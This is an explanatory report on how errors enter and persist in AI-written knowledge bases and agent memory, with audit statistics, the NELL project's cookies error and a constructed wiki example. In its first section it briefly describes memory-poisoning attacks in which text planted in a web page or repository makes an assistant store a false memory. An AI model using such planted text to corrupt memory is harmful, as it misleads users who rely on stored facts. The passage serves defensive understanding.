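# Human review and periodic source audits for AI-generated knowledge bases

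## How an AI-maintained knowledge base works and where a wrong fact can be stopped

An AI-maintained knowledge base is a lasting store of pages, notes or facts that a language model writes and updates, and that people or other models later read. Some are wikis or encyclopedias with human readers. Others hold the working notes of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps and can look up its notes from earlier ones. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a paper on wikis that people and agents write together, distinguishes the two by audience. Memory serves the agent itself, while a wiki is an external document that collaborators can also read, audit and extend. Wrong statements get into both in much the same way.

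The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. A retrieval system splits the original documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, it finds the passages that seem most relevant and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Nothing from that work carries over to the next question. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) complains that the model is "rediscovering knowledge from scratch on every question". In his design, the model reads each document when it arrives, writes what it finds into linked pages, and answers later questions from those pages.

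Whether this gives better answers depends on the setup. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, built both kinds of system from the same 24 research papers and asked each the same 13 questions. On the four questions that tested synthesis, two model judges scored the wiki about 6.6 points higher, on a ten-point scale, at connecting findings across papers. But the wiki processed about 21 times as much text per question, and a retrieval system that first split each question into parts closed most of the scoring gap.

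Mistakes can also last longer in a maintained store than under retrieval. With retrieval, a misreading affects one answer, since the model returns to the document for the next question and may read it correctly this time. In a maintained store, the model saves the misreading to a page, and later readers of that page have no particular reason to open the source document.

### The path of a claim

Here, a claim is one statement in the knowledge base that someone can check against its source. It passes through seven steps: source selection, source reading, writing, merging with existing pages, publication, reading by users or agents, and reuse in new pages.

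Source truth is the original material, such as a document, log or measurement, against which a checker can compare a stored claim. Despite the name, the source can itself be wrong about the world, and a model that copies it perfectly will still produce a false page. Choosing what to store is harder for agents than for encyclopedias. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. *Agent memory*, an overview by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives the example of a user who picks the programming language Python for one prototype, which an agent may record as a permanent preference. The same overview also describes deliberate attacks, in which someone plants text in a web page or code repository so that an assistant saves a false memory, which stays unused until a later conversation retrieves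 it.

Next the model reads the source and can misread it. Cochran found one answer that gave a p-value (a measure of statistical significance) as 0.057 where the cited passage had 0.066, and another that reversed the effect of a defence described in the source. A reader without the original has almost no way to notice these errors.

The writing step adds two kinds of error. The model may invent a statement that has no basis in the source, or it may drop a qualification, so that a drug trial that found a benefit in patients over 65 is reported as finding one in patients generally. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model-written wiki built at Tencent, lists over-generalizing from a source passage among the root causes of the wiki's errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the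 same problem in agents' notes. Summarizing removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, and the agent then went wrong on a similar task that differed only in whether it had to clean an object before putting it away. A lost qualification is probably the harder of the two errors to spot, because every remaining word may well appear in the source.

The AI then adds the new text to what is already in the store. Karpathy estimates that a single source might touch 10 to 15 wiki pages, so one misreading can spread to a dozen places, and each edit can also overwrite something that was correct. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with edits that can be exactly reversed, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files back, which should reproduce the original ledger. After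 20 edits, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Most models handled Python code almost without loss but did worse on prose and specialist formats, and giving four of the models file-editing tools did not help. Newer models may well do better. The errors were sparse but severe, so a reviewer skimming an edited page would see mostly good text.

Repeated rewriting makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues had a model solve visual puzzles using notes that it kept updating from worked examples. When the model could rewrite old notes in place, it solved 43.2% of the test puzzles. When it could add and delete notes but not edit them, it solved 64.0%. It solved 70.0% when it could only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden while it wrote, and 76.6% when it kept the raw examples and no notes. These figures measure how useful the notes were rather than whether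 they were true, but they suggest that some information is lost in the first write-up and more with each revision.

Publication makes the change visible to readers. It rarely adds false information, but it can change how much authority a claim appears to have. AAIF warns that an agent's inferences can gain too much authority when they sit beside rules that people have approved, with nothing to tell them apart. Publication also marks the start of dwell time, which is how long a wrong claim stays in the store before someone corrects it.

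A claim may become false before a user or an agent reads it, even if nobody edits the page. A manager changes jobs, or a company replaces a policy, and the old sentence stays. Retrieval can also return outdated facts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites a study in which standard retrieval returned stale facts 15 to 40% of the time when the underlying knowledge kept changing. Adding the new fact does not fully solve the problem. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Turowski (2026) gave two small models four statements, one of which contained the current answer, and both answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the answer cut accuracy to 44.6% for one model and 87.8% for the other. The gap suggests that stronger models are less affected, though neither model was close to the current frontier.

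*Beyond Memory* contrasts its own system, which leaves stale claims in place, with a successor to Karpathy's wiki that overwrites them. Turowski's result is evidence against leaving old and new claims side by side where a model will read both, but overwriting destroys the record that a later investigator would need. A version history kept outside the page text largely avoids both problems. Karpathy's wiki has one because its pages are stored in a version-control system.

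Finally, stored claims become material for new ones. Karpathy recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, which compounds errors along with insights. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less obvious loop. A faulty rule in an agent's notes shapes what the agent does, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the model later derives the same faulty rule from that record. Deleting the original rule does not remove the rules derived from it. The evidence for this loop consists of associations, which do not prove it. In all four settings where the paper made a direct comparison, however, agents that discarded such derived guidance after each task outperformed agents that stored it, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

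A wrong claim can also persist after it seems to have gone. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in the third turn of simulated 15-turn conversations and followed it for the remaining twelve. With one of their two models, the error's effect on ordinary answers dropped from 58 percentage points in the next turn to 4 points in the last. The error lasted longer in the stored memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. A knowledge base may therefore still hold an error even if no one has complained recently. Restoring the memory to its correct state reduced the remaining error by 70.2%, restoring only the conversation reduced it by 27.5%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%.

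A correction has to reach both the store and the copies. That requires provenance, a record of where each claim came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Retrieval provides a basic form of provenance because every passage has a source document. *Always-On Agents* notes that the link to the source tends to be lost during consolidation, when a model condenses many passages or notes into one.

### Where the checkpoints sit

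There are three kinds of checkpoint to place on this path: human review, second-model checks and audits.

Human review and second-model checks usually work as review gates, which a change must pass before it enters the store. They belong between merging and publication, where the reviewer can see both the new text and what it replaces. A person can also refuse a bad source much earlier. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the resulting updates, but he also allows for adding many at once with less supervision, which largely removes the human gate. Even when someone does review the changes, they may not catch a wrong fact. Laban and colleagues point out that people who delegate editing often lack the time or expertise to review the changes.

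In a second-model check, a model compares the new text with its source. The checker may be a different model from the one that wrote the text, or the same model in a separate run. The check costs little enough to run on every change, which is seldom true of human review. Many agent-memory systems do not separate writing from checking in this way. Zhang and colleagues observe that the same model both generates the notes and monitors them.

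Some checks need no judgement. *RAG Deserves an Index* (2026) describes one that ties each stored claim to a quotation and rejects the claim if the quotation does not match the source text character for character. This is a strong defence against invented quotations, but it does little about lost qualifications, because an exact quotation can still leave out the sentence that qualified it.

An audit checks claims already in the store against source truth, either on a schedule or after an alarm. In a large store, auditors check a sample. Audits catch errors that got past the gates, as well as claims that were true when they entered but have since gone stale, which no gate can catch. To find a stale claim, the auditor needs a current source, because the original document will still agree with the outdated page. For everything else, the auditor needs the original. Zhang and colleagues advise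 treating raw records as evidence rather than as waste left over from summarizing. This matters for audits because once the records are gone, an auditor can only compare pages with other pages.

### Source, consistency and truth

Checkpoints also differ in what they compare. A check can test whether a claim matches its source, whether the pages agree with each other, or whether the claim is true. A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another.

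It is easy to check a claim against the wrong source. When Cochran tested whether the cited evidence supported the wiki's answers, that evidence consisted of wiki pages, so an answer could follow perfectly from a page that misreported the paper. Cochran states explicitly that the study did not measure whether the pages were faithful to the papers. For anyone running such a knowledge base, that matters more than whether the answers match the pages.

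The checker can also fail and send reviewers looking for errors in the wrong place. Cochran's automated scorer at first found support for only 18.9% of the retrieval system's cited claims. A script had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, and with full passages the figure rose to 53.8%. Two human annotators, working on a sample, put it at 78%.

Checking whether pages agree with each other takes less work than checking them against their sources, because it doesn't require the originals. It is a large part of a lint, a periodic automatic pass over the store that looks for broken links, contradictions and stale pages. A contradiction is evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which page to fix. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the pages are right, because the same misreading may have spread to all of them. Ming and colleagues use one check to compare a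 page with its source and a separate one to compare pages with each other.

Checking whether a claim is true requires going outside the store, and often outside the source, to an independent document or a new measurement. Asking a model whether the claim sounds right is a poor substitute. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026), a paper on keeping wikis current with the news, reports that a model acting as judge rated fluency instead of accuracy when the facts were newer than its training data. Recent facts are also the ones a maintained store most often has to add.

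### How many errors get through

The catch rate of a checkpoint is the share of the wrong claims put before it that it detects. Write c₁ for the catch rate of the first gate, c₂ for the second, and so on. A gate with catch rate c lets through a share of 1 − c. If the gates catch errors independently of each other, the shares multiply:

share that escapes = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

Suppose a model writes 50 wrong claims, and each of two successive gates stops 70% of the wrong claims that reach it. On average, the first gate stops 35 and passes 15. The second stops 70% of those 15, so an average of 4.5 wrong claims enter the store, or 9% of the original 50. A third gate of the same quality would reduce the average to 1.35.

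The formula assumes that the gates are independent, meaning that the second gate catches the same share of the wrong claims the first gate missed as it does of wrong claims in general. This assumption needs evidence in each case, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the claims that get past a first check are likely to be the harder ones. If the second gate catches only 40% of the 15 wrong claims that the first gate missed, nine get through, twice as many as the formula predicts. If both gates miss exactly the same errors, as two runs of one model might, all 15 get through.

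The assumption can fail even when the checkers have nothing in common. Suppose 10 of the 50 wrong claims are faithful copies of a bad source, and both gates only compare text with source, so neither can catch those 10. If each gate catches 70% of the other 40, its overall catch rate is 56%, and the formula predicts that about 9.7 wrong claims will escape. The actual average is 13.6, made up of all 10 faithful copies and 3.6 of the others. An operator who knows only each gate's overall catch rate cannot predict this. The operator also needs to test the gates with known errors of each type and record which ones both missed.

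## NELL: an early self-built knowledge base and audits by random sample

Programs were building their own knowledge bases well before language models could write one. In January 2010, a team led by Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which extracted facts from web pages around the clock and used them to learn how to extract more. NELL stored short entries such as "Cubans are an ethnic group" rather than prose. But it reused its own output much as Karpathy recommends for wikis, and the team measured how its accuracy changed.

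*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL's design and its first 67 days of operation. The team gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 true examples of each. Four components proposed new facts. One learned text patterns such as "mayor of X" from 2 billion sentences. Another mined lists and tables on web pages. A third classified phrases by their form, treating a name ending in "Peak" as a likely mountain, for example. The last used rules it had learned to derive new relations from stored ones.

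Another program decided which proposals entered the store. It accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. It rejected facts that conflicted with existing ones, for example by putting a phrase in two mutually exclusive categories. Accepted facts, called beliefs in the paper, became training material for the components in the next round. This version of NELL never removed a belief from the store.

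This was a review gate, but it tested only whether the components agreed with each other and with the store. People spent a few minutes reviewing the rules proposed by the fourth component and approved 92% of them, but nobody reviewed the facts. The team planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of daily human help later.

After 66 rounds, NELL held 242,453 beliefs. To estimate how many were correct, the researchers drew 100 beliefs at random from each third of the run, and several people judged them. Precision, the share of beliefs that are correct, was 90% in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last, or 74% overall. Those percentages imply about 64,000 wrong beliefs, half of them from the last third. Carlson and colleagues say precision fell because NELL learned the easy facts first and because its mistakes led it to learn more mistakes. The paper does not separate the two effects,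 so the decline can't be attributed to self-training alone.

The judges also counted a fact as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, because NELL recorded no dates. Someone who needed current facts would have found more errors.

Accuracy varied widely between categories, which the average did not show. The researchers checked 14 categories and relations separately, using 25 beliefs from each third of the run, and most stayed above 90%. Accuracy for card games fell from 40% in the first third to 20% in the second and zero in the last. Spam from casino sites had filled the category with strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list", and NELL added more than twice as many entries to it in the last third as in the first two together.

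### The cookies error

NELL's best-known mistake began with a correct belief, that cookies are baked goods. From this, the text-pattern component learned that "X are enabled in" was a sign of a baked good, although the phrase usually describes browser settings. It then proposed "persistent cookies", which are files that websites leave in a browser, as a baked good. The component that looked at word forms gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies". Because both components rated the phrase as likely, NELL stored it as a baked good.

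The designers wanted components that made independent errors, so that agreement between them would be strong evidence. Here both components had learned from the same belief about cookies, so their agreement was weak evidence. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the two components' errors were not fully independent.

NELL also classed "Internet cookies" as a baked good, and Oxford University Press (2010) mentions both errors. A *New York Times* report, quoted at length in the blog post *No singularity here, move along please* (2010), describes what followed. NELL had come across a sentence about someone deleting Internet cookies, so a similar sentence about deleting files led it to class files as a probable baked good too. Mitchell told the newspaper that this had started a "whole avalanche of mistakes". The report names no others, so their number is unknown.

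Removing only "Internet cookies" would have left "files" in place, along with any patterns learned from it. Mitchell corrected the original error and then restarted NELL's learning in that category.

By then the team had begun to review the facts themselves. NELL ran without help for its first six months, and its accuracy on about a quarter of its categories and relations was much lower than on the rest. From June 2010, according to the *Times*, the researchers scanned each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks and corrected blatant errors. For the 178 categories and relations in the 2010 paper, each round would take about 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article on the project, mentions only "a few minutes" every two weeks, for a store that had reached nearly 440,000 beliefs by October. Someone who reads one belief a second gets through 300 in five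 minutes and will mostly notice the absurd ones.

NELL kept running for years, and by July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, only 3.81 million of them with high confidence. Later versions could delete beliefs, and visitors to its website could report errors. Over the first 802 rounds, people sent in 85,088 corrections, or about 2.4 a month for each category or relation.

### Auditing by random sample

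No team could check 117 million beliefs, or even 242,453, but a random sample can be used to estimate what share of them is wrong. NELL's facts later became a standard test set for methods of doing this cheaply. For *KGEval* (2016), Ojha and Talukdar paid crowdworkers to label 1,860 sports facts from NELL as true or false. The labels put accuracy at 91%, higher than the 74% in the 2010 paper, but this figure covers only sports and doesn't measure the accuracy of NELL as a whole.

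These audits check whether facts are true, not whether they agree with a source document. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) count a fact as correct if it matches the real world, and ask checkers to consult several sources where possible. (A knowledge graph stores facts as subject, relation and object, such as "Michael Jordan, graduated from, UNC".) The same statistical methods apply when auditors compare claims with their sources.

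In simple random sampling, every claim in the store has the same chance of selection. If the auditors check n claims and find a share p correct, then p is the estimate for the whole store. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives the sample size. For a margin of 3 percentage points at 90% accuracy,

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims. The sample size also depends on accuracy, and a store that is only 50% accurate needs 1,068 claims for a 3-point margin. The store's size hardly matters unless the store is small. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) needed to check an average of 116 facts for a 5-point margin on the 1,860 NELL facts, and 131 on an artificial graph of 101 million facts with nearly the same accuracy.

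The simple margin of error, known as the Wald interval, is unreliable when nearly every fact in the sample is correct. Marchesin and Silvello give the example of an auditor who checks 30 facts from a graph that is 90% accurate and finds no errors. The formula gives an accuracy of 100% with a margin of zero. Another auditor finds 53 of 55 facts correct and gets an interval from 91.6% to 101.2%, which excludes the true 90% and extends past 100%, the highest accuracy possible.

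Auditors usually make this worse by trying to save work. They check a small batch, compute the interval, and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. If the first batch contains no errors, the margin is zero and the audit stops there. At 99% accuracy, about three in four samples of 30 contain no errors. Marchesin and Silvello found that on a graph with that accuracy, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 20% of the time, compared with 82% on the NELL facts.

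The Wilson interval largely fixes this. It asks which true accuracies would be compatible with the sample, and uses the spread that each of those accuracies would produce. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the auditor with 30 correct facts out of 30, the Wilson interval is 88.7% to 100%. For the one with 53 out of 55, it is 87.7% to 99.0%. Both intervals now contain the true 90%, and both are wide enough that the auditors would have to keep checking facts. On the NELL facts, switching to Wilson raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 82% to 98%, and the auditors had to check only nine more facts on average. For a larger sample, the two methods give nearly the same interval. If 346 of 385 claims are correct, the Wilson interval is 86.5% to 92.5%.

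In the 2010 NELL estimates, a sample with 90 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true precision of 83% to 94%, and a sample with 57 correct is compatible with 47% to 66%. The decline over the run is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

A store can contain errors even when a random sample has none. If a share q of the store is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims in a row is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so zero errors in 300 claims puts the upper bound on the error rate near 1% at 95% confidence. For an error-free sample of n claims, the bound is roughly 3/n. At the 1% bound, a store of 100,000 claims would contain almost 1,000 wrong ones.

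A confidence level of 95% means that if auditors repeated the whole audit many times, 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. It is often misread as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains it. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) proposes Bayesian intervals, which can be read that way. The auditor starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each accuracy is before any checking, and updates it with the results. The answer depends partly on the prior, so the method runs several priors at once and stops when one yields a narrow enough interval. This cut annotation costs by up to 47% when the audit had to be very precise.

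None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the auditors. If 10% of the claims are wrong and the auditors recognise only 80% of the wrong ones, they will report an error rate of about 8%, however large the sample. They can correct for this by dividing the reported rate by the share of wrong claims they recognise, if they know that share and seldom mark correct claims as wrong.

### Sampling by entity or page

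Simple random sampling wastes auditors' time. Most of the sampled facts are about different entities, and for each one the auditor has to identify the person or film and find a source. Gao and colleagues timed one person checking 50 facts about 50 different entities, and then 50 facts about only 11. The second job was much quicker. They model the total time as a fixed time for each entity plus a fixed time for each fact, and the later studies use their estimates of 45 and 25 seconds. At those rates, the first job would take 58 minutes and the second 29.

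This is the argument for cluster sampling, in which auditors choose entities or pages and check several claims on each. Gao and colleagues compared three versions of it with simple random sampling, using the NELL facts and MOVIE, a graph of 2.65 million facts about films and television.

| Design | What the auditors check | Hours, NELL | Hours, MOVIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Single facts | 2.3 | 3.5 |
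| Random cluster | Every fact about randomly chosen entities | 8.25 | more than 5 |
| Weighted cluster | The same, but entities with more facts have a higher chance of selection | 1.92 | more than 5 |
| Two-stage weighted cluster | A few facts about each entity, chosen by the same weights | 1.85 | 1.4 |

The NELL hours come from simulations with the cost model, while on MOVIE people did the checking. They stopped after five hours on two of the designs, which had not yet reached a margin of 5 points. Random clusters did badly because entities differ greatly in size, so the result depended heavily on whether the sample included a few large ones. The two-stage design avoids this and limits the work on each entity. It saved 60% of the time on MOVIE but only about 20% on NELL, where most entities have very few facts. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies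 the same family of designs to checking whether software has linked names in a text to the right database entries.

Clusters have a statistical price. Claims on one page tend to be right or wrong together, because they share a source and perhaps a misreading of it. The tenth claim on a page therefore adds less information than a claim from a new page. The loss depends on the intra-page correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors fall at random across pages and 1 when every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With m claims per page, the auditors need a larger sample by the factor

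design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 claims per page and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the sample grows from 385 to 1,078. Whether checking 10 claims per page is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to open a page and its source. The table below uses a correlation of 0.2 and 25 seconds per claim. It compares Gao and colleagues' 45 seconds for starting on a new entity with ten minutes, which is closer to what an auditor might need to become familiar with a long report.

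| Claims per page | Claims needed | Pages | Hours at 45 seconds per page | Hours at 10 minutes per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 7.5 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 539 | 180 | 6.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 1,078 | 108 | 8.8 | 25.5 |

When pages are quick to open, checking three claims per page is the best of these choices, and checking ten is worse than not clustering. This fits Gao and colleagues' advice to check three to five facts per entity. When each source takes ten minutes, checking ten claims per page is best and cuts the work by more than 60%. An AI-written wiki based on long documents is probably closer to this second case.

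Auditors who sample claims in clusters but compute the interval as if they had drawn each claim separately will be overconfident. Marchesin and Silvello (2024) tested this on a graph of links between genes and diseases, with simulated errors that depended on the size of each cluster. Without the correction for clustering, the Wilson intervals were too narrow, and some estimates were as much as 14 points off. They recommend the two-stage design with a corrected Wilson interval. On the NELL facts, this took 128 checks on average, and 98% of the intervals contained the true accuracy. The same design with Wald intervals took 124 checks, but only 75% of the intervals contained the true accuracy.

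Auditors can save more time by guessing where the errors are. In stratified sampling, they sort the claims into groups, sample from every group, and weight the results by group size. The more alike the claims within each group are, the fewer auditors need to sample. Gao and colleagues grouped NELL's entities by how many facts each had, but gained nothing. When they grouped entities by their actual accuracy, which a real auditor would not know, the audit time fell from 1.85 hours to 1.04.

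Language models can supply such guesses. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, consider models too unreliable to estimate accuracy directly, so they use the models' guesses only to form the groups. People still judge a sample from every group, so a bad model makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the result. The method improved on earlier ones across six knowledge graphs totalling more than 20 million facts.

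Audits of a growing knowledge base can reuse earlier verdicts. Gao and colleagues treat each batch of new facts as a separate group, keep the old verdicts, and sample only from the new batch, which cut the cost by up to 80%. However, they consider only additions. In a wiki where a model rewrites old pages and facts go out of date, an old verdict may no longer hold, so auditors also have to recheck some old claims. Reporting each batch separately, as the NELL team did, also helps. The overall figure of 74% correct would not have shown that 43% of the beliefs NELL was by then adding were wrong.

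### How long an error stands

An audit sample can be large enough to estimate a knowledge base's error rate well, yet correcting the errors in it removes very few of the total. If 10,000 of 100,000 claims are wrong, a random sample of 385 will contain about 38 wrong claims, and correcting all of them removes about 0.4% of the errors.

The same point is clearer in terms of dwell time. Suppose audits take place at an interval T, and each audit has a probability d of catching any given error that is still in the store. An error that enters at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next audit. It takes 1/d audits on average to catch it, so after the first one it waits a further 1/d − 1 intervals. Adding the two waits gives

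mean dwell time = T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) = T × (1/d − 1/2)

If auditors check a fresh random 10% of the store every month and recognise 80% of the wrong claims they see, then d = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the mean dwell time is 12.5 − 0.5 = 12 months. If they instead check the 385-claim sample each month in the store of 100,000, the mean dwell time is 27 years. NELL's first version could not remove beliefs, so d was zero and errors stayed permanently.

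The number of errors in the store eventually settles at the number that enter each month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays. If 15 wrong claims a month get past the checks and each stays for 12 months on average, the store will settle at about 180 errors. A store that starts with no errors reaches a little over 60% of that level after a year, so an operator could easily mistake the early error counts for the long-term level.

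An operator can reduce the number of standing errors by stopping more errors at the gates or by auditing more. Halving the errors that get through, to 7.5 a month, halves the standing errors to 90. Doubling the monthly sample to 20% reduces them to about 86. Auditors who caught every error in their sample but still checked only 10% a month would leave about 142, because most errors would not be in the sample.

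Auditors can also reduce standing errors without extra checking by working through the store a tenth at a time, so that they reach every claim once every ten months. A fresh random sample each month will cover some claims repeatedly and leave others unchecked for years. With the rotation, T is 10 months and d is 0.8, which gives a mean dwell time of 7.5 months and about 112 standing errors instead of 180. However, each month's tenth is the part that has gone longest without a check, so its error rate will overstate the average for the store. An operator who also wants a fair measurement can add a small random sample.

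The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, but real errors vary. If an entry faithfully copies a bad source, d is zero in any audit against that source. The formula also treats errors as separate, but the "Internet cookies" and "files" errors were related. A correction that also covers the errors the first one led to can remove many at once.

### Random and targeted audits

Auditors who want to remove errors have good reason to look where they expect to find them. They may follow an alarm, as in the Notre Dame case below, or use a signal that marks some claims as suspect. Searching this way finds more errors per hour, but the results don't show how common errors are overall.

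*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the answer key of the original MMLongBench-Doc, which tests how well models answer questions about long documents, using 1,082 questions on 135 PDFs. The key poses the same problem as an AI-maintained knowledge base, since each answer is a stored claim that someone can check against a document. Zhang reviewed questions that one system had answered confidently but been marked wrong on, and found that the key was wrong and the system right in a fair number of them.

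The audit led to 106 corrections. In 26 cases the recorded answer did not match the document. One gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returns as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%. Other questions were ambiguous or had incomplete answers, and ten referred to a document that the test's makers had distributed under the wrong filename. Zhang publishes the page or the arithmetic behind nearly all the corrections so others can dispute them.

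Zhang states that the error rate for the whole collection remains unmeasured. The 106 corrections amount to 9.8% of the 1,082 questions, and if every correction is sound, that figure is closer to a minimum for the share of questions with some defect. The method misses any error where the system gave the same wrong answer as the key or failed to answer. Questions that ask for a count or a list did not get a full audit, and in about 95 of these a capable system disagrees with the key but Zhang could not prove the key wrong. The error rate among the questions examined would overstate the rate for the collection, because those questions were chosen for looking suspicious.

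The revision also shows that corrections can introduce errors. Zhang reworded a question about a company's "total debt" to make clear that it included leases, but the new wording was ambiguous about short-term borrowings. Another question, which asked for two further companies in a slide deck, was marked unanswerable in the key. Two rounds of review took this to mean that there were no further companies, and would have allowed "none" as an answer. An automatic check of the list found one. Without that check, the wrong answer would have stayed in the key indefinitely.

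A random audit of the original key would have been feasible. Because the collection is so small, a sample covers much of it, and about 283 questions would be enough, instead of 385, for a margin of 3 points at 90% accuracy. The sample has to be random, however. Spot-checks by editors, such as those on AI translations in Wikipedia, give an error rate only if the editors don't choose the passages themselves.

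A random sample would also show how much the targeted audit had missed. Suppose the sample contained 20 errors, and the targeted audit had already found 12 of them. The audit's catch rate would be about 60%, though with only 20 errors, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%.

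## Karpathy's LLM wiki: following one wrong number through the pages

When an audit finds a wrong claim, someone has to work out where it came from and which other pages repeat it. NELL's team corrected the "Internet cookies" error and restarted the whole category. A wiki with linked pages and a version history allows a more exact repair if it keeps the right records, and Karpathy's LLM wiki keeps some of them.

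Karpathy published the design on April 4, 2026, as a short text for people to paste into their own AI agent, which then builds the wiki with them. He deliberately left the folder structure, page formats and tools open.

The design has three layers. The raw sources are articles, papers, images and data files that the user collects, which the model may read but never change. The wiki is a folder of linked text files that the model writes and maintains, including source summaries, pages on people and concepts, and comparisons. The schema is a file of rules the model follows when structuring pages and carrying out its tasks. The user and the model revise it together over time, based on what works.

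The model performs three operations. To ingest a source, it reads the document, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, updates the related pages and adds an entry to the log. To answer a query, it finds and reads the relevant wiki pages and writes an answer with citations, which the user can keep as a new page. The third operation is lint, which the user requests from time to time.

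The model uses two files, an index and a log, to navigate the wiki. The index lists every page with a one-line summary, and the model reads it first to decide which pages to open. Karpathy finds that this works well up to about 100 sources and a few hundred pages. The log is a dated, append-only list of ingests, queries and lint passes. The wiki is under version control in Git, which stores each saved set of changes as a commit.

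### What the design checks

The user chooses every source, which keeps out some bad material. Lint compares pages with each other and looks for claims that newer sources have superseded. Karpathy reads each update himself, but this step is optional. Git and the log don't detect mistakes, but they help people investigate and undo them.

No step requires anyone to compare a summary with its source. The text doesn't specify how often to run lint or who approves a change. It calls for citations in answers but not for every statement on a page.

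Users have filled these gaps in different ways. A writer at R&D World, a trade publication, requires a citation for every factual sentence and uses scripts to reject pages that break the rules. In the comments under Karpathy's text, the user hmbseaotter describes a gate that, when a new source seriously contradicts an existing page, halts all further ingestion until a person resolves the conflict. Another commenter, theluk, shares a lint prompt that checks for missing metadata, old pages, missing topics, an outdated overview, unlinked pages and duplicates, but none of these checks involves opening a raw source.

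### A constructed example

The following example is invented. A company keeps a wiki on three software suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. According to Alder's annual report, 14% of its customers cancelled in 2025. The model misreads this and writes 41% in its summary of the report. It records the rates for Birch and Cedar correctly, as 12% and 19%.

| Page | What the model writes | What it works from | Correct version |
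|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of Alder's report | 41% of customers cancelled in 2025 | The annual report | 14% |
| Alder's own page | Alder lost 41% of its customers in 2025 | The summary | 14% |
| Comparison of suppliers | Alder 41%, Birch 12%, Cedar 19%. Birch has the lowest rate | The three suppliers' pages | Alder 14%. The rest is correct |
| Saved answer to "Which supplier is the riskiest?" | Alder, whose customers leave at more than twice Cedar's rate | The comparison | Cedar |

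The saved answer could do the most damage because someone might use it to choose a supplier. It also doesn't contain the number 41. The statement that Birch has the lowest rate, however, is true with either figure.

### Why lint passes it

Lint doesn't flag the wrong number, because all four pages give the same figure, no newer source has replaced the annual report, and every page has links. *The Wiki That Thinks*, an essay on Karpathy's design, calls this kind of agreement on an error "false coherence". Its example is a wiki that wrongly recommends SHA-256, a fast hash function, for storing passwords. The advice spreads to the pages on authentication and account security until four pages repeat it and cite each other.

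The essay supports its argument with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Suppose a model writes page Y using only source X, and then page Z using only page Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one text reveals about another. Alder's page can therefore reveal no more about the annual report than the summary does, and comparing the two pages will not recover the 14%. The limit no longer applies once the model reopens the report.

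Lint could still catch the error. If the model updated Alder's page with the report still in its context, it might write 14% there, contradicting its own summary. Adding a news article with the correct figure to the wiki would also create a contradiction. A model might also find 41% implausible. Checking for relevance and recency would not help. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a paper on filtering what agents remember, points out that a false fact can be as relevant, novel and recent as the true one. Its method instead scores each new memory on whether the source context supports it.

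An audit of an AI reviewer of scientific papers suggests how much a check can miss if it doesn't go back to the source. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a model that keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads a paper. Every strength and weakness in its final review must cite entries in that log. The paper corresponds to a raw source, the log to the wiki pages, and the review to an answer.

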